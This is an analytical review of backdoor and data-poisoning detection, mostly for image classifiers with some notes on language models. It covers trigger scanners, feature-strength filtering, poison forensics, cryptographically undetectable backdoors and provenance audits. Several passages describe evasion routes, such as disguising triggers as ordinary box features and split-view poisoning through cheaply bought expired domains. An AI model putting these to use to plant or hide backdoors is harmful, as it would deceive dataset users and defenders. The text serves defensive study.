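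In the remaining attack, the trigger resembled a third class but had internal features close to those of the target class. EX-RAY detected 75% of the networks attacked this way when the trigger was 160 pixels and 65% when it was 200 pixels.

### The carton watermark as a thought experiment

Neither version of the paper tests a known dataset artifact, so we can only reason about how EX-RAY would judge ImageNet's carton watermark. We will assume that the Chinese characters make a classifier label most pictures of some class, such as pencil sharpeners, as cartons, and that a scanner recovers the characters as a trigger. Both assumptions are generous because the watermark is large and its average effect is weak.

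The invented numbers from the earlier example also fit this case. Suppose the victim is a pencil sharpener and the target is a carton without the watermark. Map 1 responds to the watermark's characters, and maps 3 and 5 respond to the shape and surface of a box. A sharpener with the watermark then has the same feature maps as the victim with trigger B in the earlier example.

None of the 50 carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark. If a user takes the clean pictures from that set, the features that separate sharpeners from cartons are box features, with a mask of 0.83 on map 3, while the watermark's mask lies entirely on map 1. EX-RAY would therefore report an injected trigger, although the watermark was already in the source photographs.

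EX-RAY's verdict can change if the user's sample includes a carton with the watermark. That carton's feature maps would have the values 9, 6, 7, 4 and 6, and the relevant total is 22. Exchanging five sixths of map 3 lowers the total only to 17, so the network still classifies the picture as a carton. To change the classification to sharpener, the mask also has to remove the characters. The smallest mask that works for both cartons is 1 on map 1 and 0.83 on map 3. It contains the watermark's entire mask, so EX-RAY would classify the trigger as natural.

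The same model can thus get either verdict, depending on which cartons the user happens to have. If a tenth of all cartons had the watermark and the user picked ten at random, the chance of getting none with it would be

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

With five pictures, the most the organisers supplied per class in round 4, it would be 59%. A real network also doesn't simply add up its features, and EX-RAY enforces the conditions only through penalties, so one or two marked cartons might not change the mask.

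A user could run the comparison twice, once with pictures of watermarked cartons and once without them. A different result would suggest that the trigger occurs in some pictures of the class. But the user would already have to know about the watermark and have pictures that contain it, and the additional evidence would come from those pictures, not from the model.

A verdict of "natural" would not clear the supplier either. If an attacker had pasted the same characters onto the same cartons and left the labels alone, the training set would be identical pixel for pixel. The same training run would then produce the same model, and EX-RAY would have to return the same verdict. An attacker could also try to get a "natural" verdict by using something normally found on boxes, such as a strip of brown packing tape. The experiment with the pieces of dog suggests that this would sometimes work.

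### Setting the class's own features aside

EX-RAY compares features after a scanner has found a trigger. Several later methods try to separate the trigger's features from the class's own before or during the search. In UNICORN, for instance, Wang and colleagues look for internal activations that lead to the target class whatever else the picture contains, and use them to constrain the inverted trigger. A strong trigger has this effect, but so does a natural patch that works on nearly every picture.

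Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start with the ordinary features instead, because a user has clean pictures but no examples of the trigger. Their method, BTI-DBF, looks for a mask $m$ over the internal features that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x) \odot m),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x) \odot (1-m)),\, y\big)$$

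summed over the clean pictures $x$ with their labels $y$. The network should recognise the pictures from the features inside the mask and fail with those outside it. The method then trains a second network to alter pictures slightly, so that the features inside the mask stay the same and those outside it change as much as possible. It does not have to try every class as a target. Its purpose is to remove backdoors and clean suspicious inputs, and it does not decide whether a model has a backdoor in the first place.

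This division counts a feature as benign if it helps classify the user's clean pictures. The carton watermark falls outside the mask if none of those pictures contains it, and probably inside if enough of them do, so the result again depends on the sample.

The division can also fail for a planted trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, point out that this formula does not limit the size of the mask. The mask can fill up with ones, leaving no features outside it, and BTI-DBF may then miss a simple patch whose features do not stand out. *BAN* adds a penalty on the mask's size and a test that slightly changes the network's parameters. The test multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its constant term by $1+\xi$, choosing small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures. A clean network's errors should spread over many classes, while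 a backdoored network's should concentrate in the target class. Using only the features outside the mask makes this difference clearer.

Xu and colleagues report that BAN detects backdoors 9.99% more often than BTI-DBF on average. They explain the test by saying that clean networks have no backdoor neurons, but this may not be true of a network with a strong natural trigger, whose errors might also concentrate in one class. Their experiments use only dirty-label attacks, and the test might give different results for an artifact in correctly labelled pictures.

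The method closest to EX-RAY's idea is class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), from Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They note that a scanner's score for an attacked class reflects both the trigger and the class's own features, while the score for any other class reflects only its own features. CSO suppresses the class's own features during the search. This should make the attacked class stand out more and reduce false alarms from clean classes with very distinctive features.

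They motivate it with a linear classifier that gives class $k$ the score $w_k^\top y$ for a list of features $y$. With some training methods, $w_k$ is a sum of the class's training examples, each multiplied by a number that is not negative. The search then looks for the highest score among lists of length 1 that are at right angles to all of the class's clean training examples:

$$\max_{y}\; w_k^\top y \qquad \text{with } \|y\| = 1 \text{ and } y^\top y_i^{(k)} = 0 \text{ for all } i$$

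For a clean class, $w_k$ consists of exactly the directions the search must avoid, so the highest score is 0. For a class with dirty-label poisoning, $w_k$ also contains a relabelled example from another class with the trigger added, and part of that example lies outside those directions.

In the carton watermark example, the result depends on which cartons the user has. Suppose there are only two features, "box" and "characters", and the training set has one plain carton, (1, 0), and one marked carton, (1, 1). Their sum gives $w = (2, 1)$. If the user has only the plain carton, the search can still use the direction (0, 1), which scores 1, so the class looks attacked. If the user has both, no remaining direction can raise the score, so the class looks clean. The second result would be right if the watermark were accidental, but wrong if an attacker had added the same characters and left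 the labels correct.

For real networks, CSO replaces the strict condition with a penalty. It uses a small set $D_t$ of clean pictures of class $t$ to learn a mask $v_t$ for the class's own features, and adds the following quantity to a scanner's usual objective:

$$C_t = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \max\big\{0,\; \cos\big(g(x'),\; v_t \odot g(x)\big)\big\}$$

Here $x'$ is a picture with the candidate trigger, and the cosine is close to 1 if its internal features point in the same direction as the class's own. Adding the penalty to Neural Cleanse steers the search toward triggers that are small and unlike the target class. Yang and colleagues report better detection with several scanners on CIFAR-10, road signs and a reduced version of ImageNet, and promising results against an attack designed to defeat CSO. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, reports that the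 trigger in that attack contained features of the target class and describes CSO's success against it as somewhat surprising.

This partly answers the objection that an attacker can copy the class's features. The search can still find whatever a trigger adds to those features, but it has nothing to find if the trigger consists only of them. The more class features CSO suppresses, the less it can detect of a trigger such as a piece of dog or a strip of packing tape. CSO has the same difficulty with an accidental watermark as EX-RAY and BTI-DBF, because whether the characters count as class features depends on whether they appear in the clean pictures the user supplies.

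## Whether training data alone can separate a backdoor from a feature

Someone with the whole training set can see every carton with the watermark, while a user of EX-RAY may have only a few clean pictures. But Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even the whole training set cannot show whether a trigger is a backdoor. They see a trigger as one more feature of the data, which a defence can single out only by assuming something about the data or the attack.

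One objection to the common comparison with robust statistics is that nobody can describe the distribution of photographs well enough. In robust statistics, most of the data come from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Algorithms can limit the damage because they use known properties of that distribution, for instance that extreme values are rare. A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual, but so are many genuine pictures, so rarity alone does not show that an adversary added it.

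### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. A model trained on the modified dataset tended to classify pictures with hats as cats, including a picture of a dog in their example. The edited pictures look only somewhat realistic, but the researchers point out that better editing or an image generator could make the hats blend in.

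The researchers' other example needs no tampering. Many pictures in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. According to their blog post, also called *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, adding a small yellow circle to pictures of other classes reliably triggers that label, so the model classifies a fish, for instance, as a tennis ball. They also mention the antlers that a scan of clean CIFAR-10 models returned for "deer".

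Neither the paper nor the post gives a success rate for the hats or the ball, so they are hard to compare with the yellow sticker on stop signs. The ball is also a class feature, not an artifact, because a photograph of a fish beside a real tennis ball contains both objects and could reasonably be labeled "tennis ball". The plain yellow circle is a better example of an artifact, because a person would still see only a fish. The hats are closer to an accidental artifact, since a website where people post pictures of dressed-up cats could produce the same correlation without an attacker.

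### What the examples prove

Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim that triggers are indistinguishable from features with these examples, not with a theorem. The simplest case doesn't need an experiment, though. As with the Chinese characters on cartons, an attacker and an innocent collector could produce the same training set $S$, and a detector that sees only $S$ must treat the two cases alike. If it reports tampering with probability $q$, its error rates are

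$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) = q, \qquad \Pr(\text{missed attack}) = 1 - q$$

They add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

This reasoning applies only if the two datasets are identical, or so similar that no test can tell them apart. Real tampering often leaves traces, such as a pasted hat with the wrong lighting or a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A detector that searches for such traces assumes that attacks leave them, which may be a good assumption. The examples support the claim that no detector can work against every attack, but they do not show how many actual attacks a detector can find.

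Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that training data can reveal a backdoor attack under certain assumptions. A straight boundary must separate the two classes of clean examples with a margin of $\gamma$ on each side, and the attacker must move some examples by no more than $\gamma$ and give them the wrong label. If there are enough of these examples, no linear classifier with the original margin can fit the whole training set, so a failure to fit it reveals the attack.

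The proof depends on the poisoned examples being mislabelled. An accidental watermark on correctly labelled pictures counts as clean data in this theorem, and some classifier fits the clean data with the full margin, so the watermark goes undetected. Manoj and Blum also prove that if a linear model has many more input dimensions than the data use, an attacker can use a randomly chosen direction as a trigger. The attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, not a minimum share, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

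### Four assumptions behind defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail.

Some defences rely on poisoned pictures forming a separate group in the network's internal activations. The score that Anders and colleagues used to find relabelled pictures with a grey patch depends on this separation. An attacker who knows about such a defence can design poisoned pictures whose activations mix with those of clean ones.

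Other defenses assume something about the trigger's shape or size, as Neural Cleanse does when it searches for small patches. The hat breaks this assumption because it is fairly large and still looks ordinary. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for expecting small triggers. It compares models that learn their own features with simpler models whose features stay fixed, and finds that feature learning reduces the trigger size an attack needs, whatever share of the data is poisoned. This makes it harder to audit datasets by eye, because attackers who poison only a few pictures don't need a trigger large enough for a modest audit to find.

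A defence can also assume that training on poisoned pictures does not help the model with clean ones. That assumption is plausible for a stop sign labelled "speed limit", which teaches the model something false. It fails for clean-label attacks, since a picture of a cat in a hat still shows what a cat looks like. The horse pictures with the copyright tag were useful training examples for the same reason.

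The remaining assumption, about the clean data, is that the features a model needs occur in more pictures than the attacker can alter. One defence trains separate models on separate parts of the training set and combines their answers, so that a few altered pictures can affect only a few of the models. This gives a guarantee, but Khaddaj and colleagues object that many useful features are rare. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this objection in *Datamodels*. For about half of CIFAR-10's test pictures, they could make models give a wrong answer by removing fewer than 200 chosen training pictures (0.4% of the total) or by changing the labels of 35. A model that no small group of pictures can influence would lose many of these correct answers.

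### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. This assumption concerns the trigger's effect rather than its appearance. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains a hat". Its support $\Phi(S)$ is the set of training pictures that have the property.

To measure a feature's strength, they imagine training many models on random subsets $S'$ of the training set. For a picture $z$, the output $f(z; S')$ is the margin, which is the model's raw score for the picture's label minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means that the model's answer agrees with the label. The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on pictures with the feature when the subset contains exactly $k$ such pictures and leaves out the one being tested. The strength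 $s_\phi(k)$ is the gain from one more:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \in \Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big], \qquad s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average margin on pictures with hats is 2.0 after training on 40 of them and 2.1 after training on 41, the hat feature has a strength of 0.1 at $k = 40$. Khaddaj and colleagues expect "sky" or "grass" to be weak features, because one more picture of grass hardly changes the margin. A rare dog breed should be a strong feature, since each new picture makes the model noticeably better at recognising that breed.

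Strength in this sense differs from magnitude, which is how much a trigger stands out. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies magnitude in simplified linear models and finds that attack success rises with it only up to a point, then falls.

The formal assumption compares the trigger $\phi_p$, which occurs in $p$ training pictures, with every other feature that occurs in the same number of pictures. If each random subset contains a share $\alpha$ of the training set, it contains about $\alpha p$ pictures with the trigger. For some positive gap $\delta$, the assumption is

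$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \;\ge\; \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature by pointing to the attacker's goal. The model should respond to the trigger when trained on all the poisoned images but not when trained on none, so $g_{\phi_p}(0)$ is low, $g_{\phi_p}(p)$ is high, and the curve must rise steeply somewhere in between. They also argue that if another feature were stronger, it would be the more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

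That argument works well when the attacker changes labels. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" has a high margin only if the sticker outweighs the sign, so its margin measures how well the trigger works. The argument is weaker for features of correctly labelled pictures, because the strongest feature in a dataset need not be its best trigger. The margin on a carton with Chinese characters measures how well the model recognises a marked carton, not whether adding the characters to a picture of a pencil sharpener would make the model classify it as a carton. A rare dog breed may be a very strong feature, but an attacker can't add a breed to a picture of a car.

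### Estimating strength from datamodels

A defender who knew the feature could estimate its strength directly by training many models on different subsets of the data and counting the images with the feature in each subset. Because the defender does not know the feature, Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues developed to predict how a network's output depends on its training images.

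A datamodel for a picture $z$ is a list of weights $w_z$, one for each training picture. The weights of the pictures in a subset add up to the predicted margin on $z$, apart from a constant. To find them, Ilyas and colleagues train networks on $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, record each network's margin on $z$, and solve

$$w_z = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(z; S_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

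Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_i}$ is a list with a 1 for each training picture in the subset and a 0 for each of the others. The last term pushes most weights to zero, because a prediction should depend on only some of the training pictures. The same trained networks can be used for every $z$. Although the formula is simple, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual average margins on new random subsets.

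Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the weights also give an estimate of a feature's strength. Let $n$ be the number of training pictures and $p$ the number with the feature. Then

$$s_\phi \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_{z,i}\right)$$

The formula takes the average influence that pictures with the feature have on each other and subtracts the average influence of all other pictures. The subtraction is necessary because the subsets have a fixed size, so adding a picture with the feature means removing one without it.

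This invented table gives the weights for five training pictures, one per row. A and B show cats with a red square, and an attacker has relabelled both pictures as aeroplanes. C and D are two very similar photographs of a frog, and E is an ordinary cat.

| Picture tested | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (red square) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B (red square) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
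| C (frog) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D (frog) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E (cat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For picture A, the average weight inside the group {A, B} is $(0+4)/2 = 2$ and the average outside it is $(0+0-3)/3 = -1$, a difference of 3. Picture B gives the same result, so the red square's strength is 3. The same calculation gives the frogs a strength of 1, and every other pair has a negative strength.

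With five pictures, one can try every pair. For a real dataset, finding the best group is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, and a commercial solver took several days even on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues use a local search. It starts with a random group and repeatedly swaps one picture in the group for one outside it, choosing the swap that raises the total most, until no swap helps. From {A, D}, the best swap leads to {A, B}. From {D, E}, it leads to the frogs {C, D}, where the search gets stuck because every swap lowers the total.

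For this reason, the search starts 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures. Each final group adds one divided by its size to the score of every picture in it. If the search in the example starts once from each of the ten possible pairs, it ends at {A, B} seven times and at {C, D} three times. A and B then score 3.5 each, C and D score 1.5 each, and E scores 0. The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

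Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search would return precisely the poisoned pictures if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough gap. With $\varepsilon$ for the datamodels' average squared error, the gap has to satisfy

$$\delta > 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}$$

The paper does not give a value for the constant $C$, so one cannot calculate whether a particular dataset meets the condition. The proof also does not cover the local search, which can miss the best group. Evidence that the method works in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

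### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly on random halves of the poisoned training set. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and each set of 100,000 took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. Four attacks changed the labels, and the other four, called clean-label attacks, kept them. Two of the clean-label attacks also distorted the pictures slightly before adding the trigger, which makes the object harder to learn and the trigger more useful. The table gives the results after they removed the top-scoring 10% of the training pictures (20% for attack 2).

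| Attack | Labels | Poisoned share | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 2 | Changed | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | Changed | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| 4 | Changed | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| 5 | Kept, pictures distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
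| 6 | Kept, pictures distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| 7 | Kept | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| 8 | Kept | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% |

The triggers almost stopped working, and the networks' accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, nearly the same as on clean ones.

Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether the trigger was the strongest feature. Knowing which pictures they had poisoned, they computed each picture's estimated strength and measured how well it separated poisoned from clean pictures. The AUROC was 0.97 or higher for seven attacks but only 0.609 for attack 2. In that attack, subsets containing half the training set already had so many poisoned pictures that adding one more didn't change the model's output. The estimated strength was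 therefore almost zero, even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the training set raised the AUROC to 0.993.

The strength of a trigger depends on how many examples of it the model has seen, so an attack that poisons many images can look weak. The researchers could fix this easily because they knew which images to watch. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one to trust, and train a new set of networks for each.

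The search itself does not use this knowledge. Its scores separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.955. This was enough to disable the triggers, but a high score is poor evidence that any single picture is poisoned. The method removed 10% of the dataset, so in the attacks with 1.5% poisoned pictures, at least 85% of the removed pictures must have been clean.

Other defences did well when their assumptions held. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones, reduced the success rates of attacks 1 to 6 to below 1% and lowered accuracy less than removing the strongest feature did. But the triggers in attacks 7 and 8 still worked 9.9% and 26.1% of the time. Spectral Signatures, which looks for separate groups of activations, stopped attacks 5 and 6 but left success rates of 74% to 96% for attacks 1, 2 and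 4. Of the methods compared, only the feature-strength method brought the success rates of all eight attacks below 4%.

All eight attacks used artificial marks on small pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues did not report running the search on the ImageNet pictures with hats, which would have tested it on the kind of trigger that motivated the paper. Searching ImageNet would also require a table of about 1.6 trillion weights, one for each ordered pair of its 1.28 million training pictures. According to the blog post, other ways of estimating the influence of training pictures could replace datamodels.

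### The same search on data nobody poisoned

Khaddaj and colleagues don't report running the procedure on an unpoisoned dataset, but the result is partly predictable. Some pictures always get the highest scores, and a user who follows the procedure always removes a tenth of the dataset. Without A and B in the small example, the two frogs would become the strongest pair, and the user would delete them.

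Attacks 7 and 8 closely resemble an accidental artifact, because they only add a mark to correctly labelled pictures of one class. The scores identified the marked pictures well, with AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.955. The scores would have been the same if a faulty camera had made the marks.

In an ordinary dataset, the pictures in the top group might share an artifact such as the Chinese characters on cartons, or they might share antlers or a rare breed. They might also be near-duplicates, since Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive weights tend to connect similar pictures of the same class. An artifact could rank low if the model already recognises the marked pictures by the object itself, because another marked picture would then add little to the margin.

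A strong natural feature at the top of the list is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data. It can also hide a weaker planted trigger, which then stays in the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues would answer that the stronger feature deserves attention first. That makes sense for protecting the model if the feature works as a trigger, but it does not help establish what the supplier did. The scores also have no natural cut-off below which a dataset counts as clean. A user could compare them with scores from similar datasets of known history, though nobody seems to have tested how well that would work.

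The same result is useful for auditing the dataset. A trigger scanner returns a pattern that may look like noise, whereas this search returns a list of training pictures that a person can check for a shared logo or background. Ilyas and colleagues already use datamodels similarly on untampered data, to find groups of related pictures and to find test pictures that nearly duplicate training ones. An auditor who found a suspicious mark could confirm it with an insertion test before changing anything.

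Automatic removal is harder to justify. If the top group is a rare breed, deleting it makes the model worse at recognising that breed and removes no trigger. If the pictures in the group share a watermark, editing it out or spreading it across all classes would keep those pictures in the dataset. The method is therefore more useful for finding groups for a person to examine than for choosing which pictures to delete.

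### Backdoors that are not in the data

Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable concern an adversary who trains the model, not one who supplies pictures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. In one construction, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can find this backdoor, even with access to the full model and training data, if some standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

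Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend such results to a class of deep networks. Their networks start with a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses the input, and the later layers must not distort distances too much. The trainer chooses $A$ together with a secret pattern $z$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

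so the network gives nearly the same output for two clearly different inputs. This could produce a false match between two pictures, but it does not move pictures to a chosen target class, as a trigger does. The backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would give a tester only a very small advantage.

These constructions leave the training data unchanged, so a strength search has no group of pictures to find, and neither result proves that poisoned data look like clean data. An accidental watermark cannot produce such a backdoor, because the trainer has to choose the random numbers and the secret key together. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their standard of undetectability, and cite Spectral Signatures as the reason. That defence failed against three of the label-changing attacks on CIFAR-10, but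 other methods caught all three. To guard against a dishonest trainer, a client would need control over the training run, for instance by supplying the random numbers or requiring proof that the trainer drew them fairly.

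## What a data provenance audit can establish

An attacker and an honest supplier can deliver identical pictures, so telling the two suppliers apart requires records. A provenance audit examines where the training examples came from, who handled them and how they changed. After a scanner raises an alarm, the auditor can start by examining the model and the pictures to find out which pictures matter, then check the records.

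### From an alarm to a mark

A scanner may return a fragment of a mark or a pattern that looks like noise, so the auditor has to work out which real mark it corresponds to. Misclassified pictures from actual use can help. BEAGLE, a tool by Cheng and colleagues, splits each of these into a clean picture and a trigger. It needs the model, a few misclassified pictures and about 100 clean ones. The triggers it recovered had a success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for an earlier method.

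Auditors can then test a suspected mark by inserting it into pictures of every class except the one it is associated with, using a different mark of the same size, contrast and position as a control. If only the suspected mark shifts predictions to the associated class, the model has probably learned to respond to that mark in particular rather than to any overlay. This result is equally consistent with an attack and an artifact.

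The auditor next looks for training pictures that carry the mark, for instance with image-matching or text-recognition software. If there are none, the cause may be a genuine class feature such as antlers, a pretrained network that the developer built on, or a trainer who tampered with the model directly. The dataset could still be the cause, however, because in the hidden-trigger attack the trigger never appears in a training picture.

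### Tracing a mistake to its training pictures

An auditor who can't recognise the mark can still trace its effect. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start from one wrong answer and search for the training pictures that caused it. They look for a group because a single poisoned picture usually has too little effect to measure.

Their tool needs the model and the complete training set. For each training picture, it estimates how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that picture, and it divides the pictures into two clusters with similar effects. It then checks whether one of the clusters is innocent. Let $x_a$ be the misclassified picture, $y_a$ the wrong class, $F$ the model, and $F^-$ the model after it has forgotten the cluster. The tool clears the cluster if

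$$\ell\big(F(x_a),\, y_a\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(F^-(x_a),\, y_a\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model is confident of the wrong answer, so the condition means that the model is at least as confident of its mistake without the cluster as with it. The tool sets that cluster aside, divides the remaining pictures again, and stops when it can't clear any more clusters.

The tool continues training the existing model, because retraining it for every cluster would take too long. This further training makes the model give all classes the same probability on the cluster's pictures while keeping its answers on the rest. In a CIFAR-10 model with a yellow square as the trigger, the loss for the wrong class was 0.09 at the start (a probability of about 91%), 0.02 after doing this for an innocent cluster (about 98%) and 6.91 after doing it for a poisoned one (about 0.1%).

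The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned pictures that the tool flagged.

| Attack | Labels | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Changed | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Yellow square | Changed | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Eyeglasses worn by volunteers | Changed | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
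| Bullseye Polytope | Kept | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | Kept | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |

Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search the training set for a recovered trigger. The adapted method did nearly as well on the yellow square in CIFAR-10 but found none of the poisoned photographs with eyeglasses.

Even with 99.1% precision, the tool can lead to false accusations. The attack on ImageNet poisoned about 128,000 pictures, or 10% of the training set. At these rates, the tool would also flag about 1,150 clean pictures, each with its own source.

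Attackers who tried to evade the tool mostly weakened their attacks. In a face-recognition model, making the poisoned pictures resemble clean ones lowered the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tool's precision fell only from 99.5% to 95.9%.

The two attacks in the table that kept the labels alter training pictures almost invisibly so that the model misclassifies one particular test picture, without using a trigger. Shan and colleagues tested only one clean-label attack with a trigger, and it was on a malware detector. They did not test a visible mark on correctly labelled pictures of one class, which is what an accidental watermark looks like.

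Shan and colleagues tested whether the tool attributes ordinary mistakes to poisoning. It raised no false alarm on 100 randomly chosen errors for each dataset, or on pictures they had altered to fool a clean model. They argue that such errors depend on details of the whole model, so making it forget either cluster changes its answer and the tool can rule out neither. But a mistake caused by a watermark should behave like one caused by poisoning, because the model would still make it after forgetting the unmarked pictures but probably not after forgetting the marked ones. The tool would then trace the mistake to the watermarked cartons and report an attack. The randomly chosen errors may include few mistakes of this kind, and Shan and colleagues do not say whether any involved an artifact.

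Later work on data attribution, which links a model's output to its training examples, has had mixed results with planted triggers. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Shan and colleagues' method works less well when the training data are unbalanced. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the trigger was a small black-and-white grid on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. Methods that estimate each image's influence separately did poorly at finding the images responsible.

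The evidence from language models is just as uneven. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect detection of 250 poisoned examples among 5,000. *Daunce* (2025) regularly found poisoned examples among the most influential ones without access to the model's parameters. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), however, one method's AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.73 depending on which part of the model's output it traced, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

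In all these backdoor tests, the researchers planted the trigger themselves so that they would know the right answer and could measure success. A documented artifact such as the carton watermark would also have provided a known answer, but no published test seems to have used it. For now, a traced group of pictures is a good place to look for a mark but poor evidence that anyone planted it.

### Counts and labels

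Once the auditor has the marked pictures, they should count them in each class. If the mark is no more common in the target class than elsewhere, the auditor has to keep looking for a cause. An uneven count is only a correlation, so the auditor should also edit the mark out of the training pictures, retrain the model and repeat the insertion test. If the mark no longer works, the marked pictures were the cause. The auditor still can't tell from the counts whether an attacker or a careless collector was responsible.

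Labels can distinguish some of these cases. Suppose that a dataset with 50 classes contains 200 marked pictures that are labelled "kettle" but show various other things. If annotators mislabel 5% of pictures and their errors are spread evenly across the other classes, they label a picture of something else "kettle" about once in 1,000 times. Two hundred independent mistakes of this kind are practically impossible, so dirty-label poisoning becomes the leading explanation. Researchers poisoned data in this way when they relabelled photographs of tables with pencils as chairs.

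However, honest errors can share a cause. An import script that gives every picture in a folder the label of the first one could mislabel all of one supplier's pictures in the same way, including those with the logo. The auditor can test this explanation by checking the labels of pictures without the logo in the same folder. If they have the same wrong label, the script is the more likely cause.

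Correct labels rule out a dirty-label attack with this mark, but they are consistent with both clean-label poisoning and an innocent artifact. An auditor cannot tell these two apart from the pictures alone because, as Khaddaj and colleagues argued with their example of hats, a planted feature can look the same as one that occurs naturally. The auditor therefore has to find out who supplied each picture, when the mark first appeared on it, and whether anyone changed the picture later.

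### Why a stored link does not fix a picture

The publishers of many large image datasets distribute only an index of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion such pairs. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that the images at those addresses can change while the index stays the same. They use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this, because the person who compiled the index and the person who trains on it see different images.

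The attack is cheap because domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them and choose which file each old address returns. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. Collecting the addresses for another index, COYO-700M, took almost a year, so 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains the day it came out. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

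To find out whether people still download these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each of ten indexes and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because they served no images.

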